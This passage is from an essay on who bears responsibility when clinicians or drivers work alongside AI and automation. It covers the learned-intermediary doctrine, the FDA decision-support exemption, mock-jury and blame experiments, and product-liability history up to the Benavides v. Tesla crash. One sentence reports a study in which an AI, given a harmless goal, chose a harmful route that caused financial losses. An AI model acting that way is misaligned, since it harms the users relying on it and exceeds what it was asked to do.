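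The doctrine starts from the maker's ordinary duty to warn of dangers it knows or should know about. A patient can get a prescription product only through a doctor, who knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks. A maker that adequately warns the doctor has therefore generally met its duty to warn the patient. The doctor then decides whether to use the product and explains its risks, and the patient can sue a doctor who does either carelessly. If the maker's warning was inadequate, the patient usually must still show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did.

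The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient can still sue over a badly made or badly designed product. Courts make exceptions when no doctor is really exercising judgement, as in some mass vaccination programmes. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the maker must warn health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the maker has reason to know they are not in that position, it must warn the patient.

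This condition makes it uncertain whether the doctrine fits software whose reasoning a doctor cannot inspect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, so opacity alone is not the problem. But doctors can usually act on a drug warning. If a drug causes bleeding in people with kidney disease, the doctor can test the patient's kidneys and choose another drug. A warning that software misses 5 per cent of brain bleeds does not help the doctor identify which scans the software got wrong.

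The doctor can sometimes check the output in another way. A radiologist can look at the scan, and a doctor who receives a strange drug dose can compare it with the published guidelines. It is much harder to check a prediction that a patient has a 12 per cent chance of dying within a year, because nothing in the examination room corresponds to that figure. The doctrine fits software reasonably well when the doctor can check the answer independently and knows for which patients the software tends to fail. Otherwise, a warning shifts responsibility to a doctor who can do little to reduce the risk.

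### An exemption that relies on the doctor

US device law makes a similar assumption about doctors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's latest guidance on the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

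- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as test results, patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

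The FDA recommends that makers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from and how well the algorithm performed. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The agency does not ask makers to disclose every step of the calculation, so a doctor may be able to "review the basis" for advice without being able to retrace how the software reached it.

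Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review its output independently. The guidance also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may escape oversight, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours may not. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time critical".

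The FDA normally treats software that gives a single specific answer as directing the doctor's judgement, which rules out the exemption. In its guidance, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. This helps makers, but a doctor who sees only one recommendation has to think of any alternatives unaided.

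The exemption itself imposes no duty on the doctor. It depends on what the maker intends the software to do, and the guidance is not binding. But suppose a company sells a program that recommends chemotherapy doses, with a label telling oncologists to review the basis for each recommendation. If the program qualifies for the exemption, the FDA does not check its accuracy before sale. Suppose an oncologist then follows a wrong recommendation without reviewing it, and the patient is harmed. The review condition that let the company avoid regulation now becomes a standard of care for the oncologist, because the patient's lawyer can use the label as evidence of what a careful oncologist would have done. The company can also use the label to argue that the oncologist was the safeguard.

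The condition benefits doctors because a company that wants the exemption has to give them information it might otherwise keep secret. The exemption also doesn't prevent a patient from suing the company. But the company only has to make review possible, which leaves the doctor to carry it out for every patient.

### Medical boards and biased tools

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards that license doctors, took a similar position in April 2024, when it adopted a policy that makes doctors responsible for how they use AI. Under the policy, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to explain the resulting decision. The policy is advice, and each state board decides whether to follow it. A board can take away a doctor's licence but has no power over a software company, so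 it could act only against the doctor even if it believed the software was mainly at fault.

A 2024 federal rule places a duty on hospitals, clinics, insurers and doctors that use decision tools and receive federal health funding. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's provisions on gender identity, but left the duty on decision tools in place for other kinds of discrimination.

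The duty makes sense for a large hospital, which can test a tool on its own patients and refuse to buy it. A doctor with a small practice may not know what the tool's inputs are. The health department said that, in judging whether a user's efforts were reasonable, it would consider the user's size and resources and the information the developer had supplied. These allowances are sensible, but the rule does not apply to a developer that receives no federal health funding, even though the developer chose the inputs.

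### What mock juries decided

In an American malpractice trial, jurors often decide whether the doctor was careless. Legal scholars had predicted that jurors would punish any departure from standard care, whatever the software recommended. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the scholars concluded that the legally "safest" way to use medical AI was to confirm decisions doctors would make anyway.

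In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor asked an AI system what dose of a chemotherapy drug to give. The system recommended either the standard 900 milligrams or a nonstandard 4,500, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a lower rating meant a higher risk of liability.

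Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They added German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
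| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejects | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard | Accepts | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

In 2020, Americans rated a dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether or not the dose was standard. Choosing the standard dose added only 0.68 points. They considered a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose slightly less reasonable than one who followed it. In 2023, the AI's support added only 0.42 points, and the difference between accepting and rejecting the unusual dose was no longer statistically significant. The later survey worded its question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinions of AI. In both surveys, however, giving standard care did not fully protect a doctor who had rejected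 the AI's advice.

The ratings came from individuals who read a short story, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the main results. Most of the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so many participants might not have held the doctor liable.

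Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

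In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the increase came entirely from the AI having been right.

Telling participants how often the AI missed bleeds helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those told its false omission rate, the share of scans it calls clear that contain a bleed. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

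### The bind

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 head scans, 20 of which show a bleed. The software flags 18 of the bleeds and 49 scans without one. A radiologist reviews the 67 flagged scans, correctly dismisses 45 of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real bleed. The radiologist was right in 45 of the 46 cases where they overruled the software, and saved 45 patients from unnecessary tests. None of those 45 patients will sue. The only case that can reach a jury is the dismissed bleed, and the jury will hear that the radiologist ignored a correct warning.

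A radiologist can try to avoid lawsuits by following up every finding the AI flags, because an unnecessary scan seldom leads to a large claim. But the extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and somebody has to pay for them. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes this incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

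In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 32 per cent said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Only 6 per cent said they looked less carefully at scans it had called negative, but the survey did not measure their attention, and people are poor judges of their own attention.

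Doctors may be penalised for using the independent judgement that the law calls for. The FDA exemption rests on the assumption that doctors will not rely primarily on the software. If the mock juries are a good guide, a doctor who disagrees with the software and turns out to be wrong is in a worse position than one who never had it. A doctor who agrees with the software is safer, even when both are wrong. Both effects push doctors towards agreeing with the software, which makes them less useful for catching its mistakes.

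Tobia and colleagues see the same incentive more favourably, as a sign that liability law will not stop doctors from using helpful AI. If software is more accurate than doctors, encouraging them to follow it could prevent more injuries than it causes. That is a good reason to encourage deference in general, but it doesn't show that a particular doctor was careless to disagree. The argument also weakens the case for holding doctors responsible for the software's mistakes, since the law would be encouraging the deference that lets those mistakes reach patients.

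Hospitals may be able to reduce radiologists' legal risk by having them read each scan before they see the AI's output and again afterwards. In an experiment that Penn State describes, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan first may also help the patient. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that wrong AI output can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. But a second reading takes time that the software may have been bought to save, and nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

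### Time, information and authority

Doctors differ from the Therac-25 technicians because they have years of training, can examine the patient and can refuse the advice. They are also well paid to take responsibility for difficult decisions. If software flags a spot on a scan, looking at it again takes little effort and may save a life, so a duty to do so passes the test of control, knowledge, benefit and burden. But the doctor cannot tell in advance which flags are correct, so a duty to be right whenever the software was right fails that test.

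Doctors can independently review a machine's output only if they have enough time to form their own opinion. The FDA accepts this for software used for urgent decisions, but routine decisions can also be rushed. If a hospital buys software to double the number of scans each radiologist reads, it takes away the time radiologists need for independent review. The hospital should then bear more of the responsibility for what they miss.

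The doctor also needs to know how well the software performs on patients like the one being treated, and the developer's figures may not be enough. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the alert level they studied, the program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition. It performed much worse than its developer had reported. No doctor could have discovered this from the bedside, because it took records from more than 38,000 hospital stays.

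Finally, the person using the software needs the authority to overrule it. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged a patient for sepsis. She had the training and had seen the patient, and she believed the alert was wrong, but hospital rules required a blood test unless a doctor approved an exception. She could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. Doctors usually have more freedom, though an employer can restrict it by tracking how often they disagree with the software or by making each disagreement slow to record.

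### Few real cases

There is little evidence of how courts will handle any of this. In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed about 800 American court decisions and found only 51 that concerned physical injuries involving software, most of it conventional. No published American judgment seems to decide directly whether a doctor was negligent for following or rejecting a machine-learning tool's advice. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, so the lack of judgments is weak evidence of how often doctors or their insurers have already paid.

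Opinions are divided on who should be legally responsible when AI causes harm. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of AI's effects on the profession, cites a European survey in which 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to be responsible and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, suggests that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

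The closest American precedent may be *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), in which a man suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with the company's da Vinci surgical robot. The company argued that it had met its duty by warning the surgeon. The Washington Supreme Court held that it also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, because the hospital decided which surgeons could use it and had to keep its patients safe. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had cleared the company without being told of this duty. The same reasoning could apply to diagnostic software, which a hospital often selects and installs before any of its doctors see it.

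## Whom people blame when a human and a machine fail together

People who were not there often decide who gets blamed for an accident, whoever the law names. Jurors divide fault, reporters choose whom to put in the headline, and managers decide whom to discipline. If their ordinary judgement reliably favoured machines, the humans nearby would take the blame even under well-designed rules. Psychologists have tested this with invented accidents. In some experiments people blame the human more, and in others they blame the machine or its maker more. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared different things.

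### Sharing a mistake with software

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments about errors in bank lending. Each participant read that an internal investigation had found a two-member team responsible for a mistake in processing loan applications. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Nothing in the story showed which member had made the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility on a slider, where 100 put all of it on the first human. That human was the participant in some versions and another employee in others.

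| Study | Participants | Mistake | First human | Score when paired with AI | Score when paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | Employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
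| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | Employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Having an AI partner raised the human's share by 7 to 13 points. (The paper's summary gives 65.6 for the falsified records, which would make the largest gap 14, but 64.6 fits its other calculations better.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Participants judged themselves less harshly than another employee, as people usually do, but an AI partner raised both scores by about the same amount.

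Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seems freer to question the decision. In Study 2, participants rated each team member's autonomy, and the human scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 with another human. In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point rise in responsibility, so most of the effect still needs another explanation. Participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer.

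The researchers tested two other explanations. Participants did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth when working with an AI. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

All four experiments used imagined scenarios from a single industry. The researchers released their data but did not publish an analysis plan in advance. The slider let participants divide responsibility only between the human and the software. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer when nobody knows who erred, which makes sense for two human coworkers. But participants who thought that software cannot be responsible, and that its maker should answer for it, could not say so, and the nearest available answer was to put all the responsibility on the human. Some of the effect may therefore come from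 leaving out the bank and the software company.

### Two drivers and one pedestrian

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) did let participants blame the industry. They described cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and was supposed to correct errors. Either could be a human or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In the other, both made mistakes, because the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second failed to swerve away. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. In most of the studies, the ratings for a machine driver were of either the car or the company that made it.

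When only one driver erred, that driver got most of the blame. In the first study, which had 786 participants, a human who wrongly swerved got a blame score of 87, and a machine that did the same got 84. When both erred, people blamed the machine less than the human. With the machine driving and the human monitoring, the human scored 73 and the machine 57. With the roles reversed, the human scored 78 and the machine 53. When machines filled both roles and made the same errors, each scored about 68, so having a human fail beside it reduced a machine's blame.

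Low expectations of the machine do not seem to explain this. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported that participants considered the human and the machine equally competent.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies. The third study, in which the car had to hit either one person or five, found a gap of 3.6 points in the published version, but no significant gap in the earlier version, which also counted programmers as part of the industry. The fourth presented the crash as a newspaper article to 375 people and found a gap of about 11 points. The fifth showed the same kind of article to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans and found a gap of only 2.6 points. It had the best sample of the five, so its result deserves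 the most weight.

### Drivers who are asked to take over too late

People seem to make little allowance for drivers who may be unable to correct the machine in time. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people each read one of five versions of a crash. The car had driven itself for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to do so. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, had chosen to do something distracting, such as reading the news, or had let their mind wander.

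Participants rated the driver, the car and the manufacturer separately, so they could have blamed all three heavily, but they blamed the car about 65 points less than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but they blamed that driver about 10 points more than an attentive one.

Beckers and colleagues are only partly right to see a mismatch here between blame and ability, because a driver can be at fault for becoming unable to react, as a drunk driver is. This reasoning is much weaker for a driver whose mind wandered, since people who supervise reliable automation cannot stay alert for hours just by deciding to. Participants still blamed this driver about as much as one who had chosen to read the news.

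### How overseers judge themselves

People who do the supervising may see things differently. In the preregistered study *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short emergencies. In each one, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and an AI greyed out those it classified as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure.

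Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible than those in the other three groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference, so even a small choice preserved the feeling of responsibility. However, limiting people to one option was also the only restriction that improved safety, leading to better decisions in the first nine rounds.

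Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly between the groups. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that the same was true of ratings of the AI, but their results include a significant difference in those ratings between the one-option and six-option groups.

This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people accept more responsibility when their partner is an AI. In both experiments, people felt more responsible when they seemed to have had a real choice. In the bank scenarios, the human kept their freedom and the AI partner seemed less free, while the drone's interface took away the human's freedom. Faas and colleagues did not ask outsiders to judge the overseers. If outsiders are as unforgiving as the participants in the driving experiments, they could blame someone whose only job is to press "approve" for a decision that person never felt was their own.

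### When people are harder on the machine

In another group of experiments, people judged a machine more harshly than a human who did the same thing. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) is the most relevant to the law because its participants were 967 trial judges. In the first of its two studies, the judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver or, in the other version, the sensors of a driverless taxi. The judges also read that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

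On average, the judges in this study put 52 per cent of the fault on the driverless taxi and 43 per cent on the human-driven one. That difference can decide whether the pedestrian gets any damages. In Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, where the judges came from, a claimant who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. Among the judges who read about the driverless taxi, 67 per cent gave it at least half the fault, enough for the pedestrian to recover something. Among those who read about the human-driven taxi, 51 per cent did.

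In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering. The injury was identical in both versions, but the average award was $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a human drove it. The median award was $100,000 in both. The averages differed because judges in the driverless version were less likely to award nothing and awarded very large sums somewhat more often.

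Laypeople also tend to blame the machine more than the human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that machine drivers received more blame than human ones across different situations, and that mistakes in simple situations drew more blame than mistakes in new or complex ones. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments by Peng Liu and Yong Du on cars with human-supervised automation. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, participants judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it, and thought the victim should receive more compensation.

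People sometimes blame an automated car for a crash it did not cause. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator study in which another vehicle clearly caused the crash. Participants who drove manually blamed the other vehicle, but those who used an automated system blamed the system.

The manufacturer is a more obvious party to blame when a car has no human driver. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided blame among the user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. For fully autonomous cars, they blamed the manufacturer and the government heavily and the user little. But in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 people and found that participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the passengers of an ordinary taxi, though neither controlled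 the vehicle. Participants seem to have expected someone who chooses a driverless car to foresee what it might do.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who failed | Whom participants could hold responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A team, with the culprit unknown | The two team members | More on a human paired with AI than on one paired with a human |
| Awad and colleagues, one error | Human or machine | The human, and the car or its maker | More on whoever erred |
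| Awad and colleagues, two errors | Both | The human, and the car or its maker | More on the human |
| Beckers and colleagues | The automation, then the driver | Driver, car and maker | Far more on the driver |
| Rachlinski and Wistrich | Taxi and pedestrian | Taxi and pedestrian | More on a driverless taxi than on a human-driven one |

Blame depends most on whether only one party erred or both did. In the experiments covered here, people blame a machine that fails alone at least as much as they blame a human. They blame it less only when a human has failed too, or when nobody knows which of them failed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern. In its first study, a user gave an AI a harmless goal, and the AI chose a harmful way of reaching it, causing financial losses. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user, who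 had made no obvious mistake.

The experiments also involve different comparisons. Rachlinski and Wistrich compared a machine with a human doing the same job in a separate version of the story, while Awad and colleagues compared a machine with a human in the same car. Someone can consistently think both that a driverless taxi should have done better than a human driver and that a human who was supposed to watch the machine should have stopped it.

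Acting last seems to matter less than one might expect from Elish's moral crumple zones, which often involve an operator who failed to step in at the end. When both the human and the machine made errors in Awad and colleagues' crash scenarios, people blamed the human more, whether the human was the main driver or the backup. The representative sample showed no significant effect of acting last.

Participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment mostly blamed the driver, even though they could blame the manufacturer as much as they liked. Whether the human had a job to do mattered more than the option to blame the manufacturer, since users of fully autonomous cars received little blame.

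Researchers disagree about why people are more lenient toward a machine that has a human partner. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people consider the machine superior, so a human who overrides it or fails to use it properly looks worse. The equal competence ratings in Awad and colleagues' experiments count against this explanation. Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see the machine as less free. This is consistent with the equal ratings, because a machine can be very capable and still have little choice about what it does.

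### From ratings to verdicts

None of these experiments measured a real verdict. Most participants, like the mock jurors who judged doctors, only read a short written scenario. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that emotional details and public commentary can change how people react to a real crash, and that expert witnesses and careful instructions can correct some of a jury's biases.

Ratings of blame also don't translate directly into money. Participants in Awad and colleagues' experiments rated each party on a separate scale, while jurors who divide fault must make the shares add up to 100 per cent. If jurors split the damages in proportion to the ratings, a human who monitored the machine would bear 56 per cent in the first study and about 51 per cent in the representative one, and the maker would still owe nearly half. People may also want the party they blame less to pay more. *Blaming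 the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

Many of the experiments let people blame the AI, which a court cannot do. In court, any fault that a juror would have given to the machine has to go to somebody else, such as the maker, the user or the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after researchers remove the AI from the list of parties they can blame. Without such a comparison, blame placed on a machine is weak evidence that its maker would have to pay.

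Predictions about juries therefore differ. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient towards carmakers when both driver and machine err, and suggest that federal safety standards may be needed. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, concluded from earlier product liability cases about vehicles that manufacturers are right to worry about liability. The two predictions partly concern different cars, since Marchant and Bazzi wrote about vehicles that can operate without a human driver. The split verdict in *Benavides* does not show which prediction is right, because one case cannot show how the jury would have divided the blame if the second driver had been a human instead of a machine.

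## Product liability: the maker's duties and the user's fault

An American jury can assign a carmaker fault for a crash only if the injured person shows that the maker breached a legal duty, usually by selling a defective car. In the nineteenth century, makers owed this duty almost only to people who bought from them directly. During the twentieth century, judges extended it to other users and then to bystanders, and came to expect makers to plan for careless drivers. But a maker can still shift responsibility back to the user by pointing to a warning, an obvious danger, misuse or the user's carelessness. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a woman killed beside a Florida road in 2019, involved almost all of these rules.

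### How makers came to owe a duty to strangers

The old rule came from an 1842 English case, *Winterbottom v. Wright*. A contractor had promised the Postmaster General to keep a mail coach in repair, but the coach broke down and injured its driver. The driver could not sue the contractor because he was not a party to the contract. American courts adopted the rule, with exceptions for products such as poisons. It suited companies that sold through dealers, because only the dealer had a contract with the company, and the dealer was seldom the person injured.

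*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) removed this barrier in New York, and other states followed. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown from it when defective wood in a wheel gave way. Another company had made the wheel, but there was evidence that Buick could have found the defect with a reasonable inspection. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if a product will endanger life when carelessly made, and its maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it, the maker must make it carefully, regardless of any contract. Cardozo noted that Buick's argument would have limited its duty to the dealer, the one person who was almost certain not to use the car.

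MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, which is hard for someone who has never been inside the factory. *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) removed that requirement in California. William Greenman was using a power tool when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. Experts testified that the machine's screws were too weak for its normal vibration. Justice Roger Traynor held that a maker is strictly liable if it knows people will use its product without inspecting it and a defect then injures someone. He wanted the companies that sold defective products to pay for the injuries, because injured people had no power to protect themselves.

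In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the same court extended strict liability to bystanders, reasoning that they deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car and choose another. Thirty-one years earlier, it had taken away Vincent Meincke's verdict because he had crossed in the wrong place. Nobody accused the bystanders in *Elmore* of breaking a rule, so the cases raised different questions, but by 1969 the court paid much more attention to what a bystander could realistically do.

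### Larsen and the careless driver

In all these cases the defect caused the accident, but in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) it did not. A head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair back into Erling Larsen's head, and Larsen claimed only that the column's design had made his injuries worse. General Motors replied that cars are not meant for collisions, so it had no duty to design them for collisions. Another federal appeals court had accepted this argument two years earlier.

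The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Larsen's case, rejected General Motors' argument. It reasoned that collisions are a foreseeable result of driving, whoever is at fault, so the maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. The maker pays only for the harm that a safer design would have prevented. If Larsen's injuries would have cost him $20,000 with a safer steering column and cost him $100,000 with the actual one, General Motors would owe $80,000.

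After *Larsen*, a carmaker could no longer defend a dangerous design by arguing that a good driver would not have crashed. A car had to be reasonably safe even when its driver made a mistake, just as it already had to be on wet roads. The court did not require makers to build a foolproof car, and carmakers' lawyers have relied on that limit ever since.

*Larsen* required carmakers to limit the harm from a driver's mistake. A driver-assistance system may make inattention more likely, because people who supervise reliable machines stop watching them. If a carmaker can predict this, it may have to go further and design the system so that inattention is less likely to cause a crash.

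### Two tests for a defective design

The wheel on MacPherson's car was a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product differed from what its maker intended. Lawsuits over automation more often concern the design, where every car behaves as planned. American courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective, and Florida uses both. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*, sets them out from Florida decisions:

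- Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

The risk-utility test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Let B be the full burden of the alternative design, including lost usefulness and any new dangers. Let p₀ be the probability of an accident with the existing design, p₁ the probability with the alternative, and L the size of the loss. The case for requiring the alternative is strong if

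B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

An alternative design can create new dangers that outweigh its safety benefits. Suppose wider automatic braking would prevent ten crashes a year but cause fifteen equally serious ones by braking for things that aren't there. That design would be worse even if it cost nothing. Because the test is whether the maker's choice was reasonable, "strict" liability for a design is often close to ordinary negligence.

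The consumer expectations test works better for familiar failures than for new technology. Everyone expects a parked car not to catch fire, but few people in 2019 had a clear idea of what a self-steering car would do at a junction. A maker's advertising can raise consumers' expectations. The test also suits bystanders poorly, because they did not choose the car and may be exposed to risks that its buyer would accept.

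### Warnings, obvious dangers and misuse

A maker that warns of a danger has some protection from liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, and did not consider a product defective if it was safe when they did. This put the responsibility on anyone who ignored the warning. The *Restatement (Third)* (1998) rejected that approach for designs. Under it, a maker that can reasonably design out a danger must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place.

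The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to fit it to a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld an award against the maker, because competitors already used a design less likely to burst and the maker could foresee that some mechanics would ignore or miss the label. A warning is enough on its own only when no reasonable redesign would remove the danger, as with a sharp kitchen knife.

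An obvious danger usually removes the duty to warn. In one Florida case that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites, an appeals court overturned a verdict because the maker of nine-foot-high equipment did not have to warn workers that they could fall off the top. Some courts once also excused makers from liability for a dangerous design if the danger was obvious. New York abandoned that rule in 1976 and Florida in 1979, because it rewarded makers for leaving a hazard in plain sight. In Florida, a maker can still argue that a user who saw the hazard should have been more careful.

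A user's misuse helps the maker's defense only if the maker could not reasonably have predicted it. People stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should bear a standing adult, but its maker need not plan for someone using it as a sledge. The court treats a predictable misuse as one of the product's foreseeable risks and asks whether a reasonable design would have reduced that risk, so the maker does not have to prevent the misuse by every possible means.

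Comparative fault is less drastic than these defences because it can reduce the maker's payment without eliminating it. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court decided that a driver's carelessness could reduce damages even when the maker was strictly liable. Most states now compare the user's negligence with the maker's strict liability in some way, although negligence depends on a person's conduct and strict liability on whether the product was defective.

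### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo from his office in Boca Raton. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline about a flight. He dropped the phone, bent down for it, went through a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction, and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside it, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

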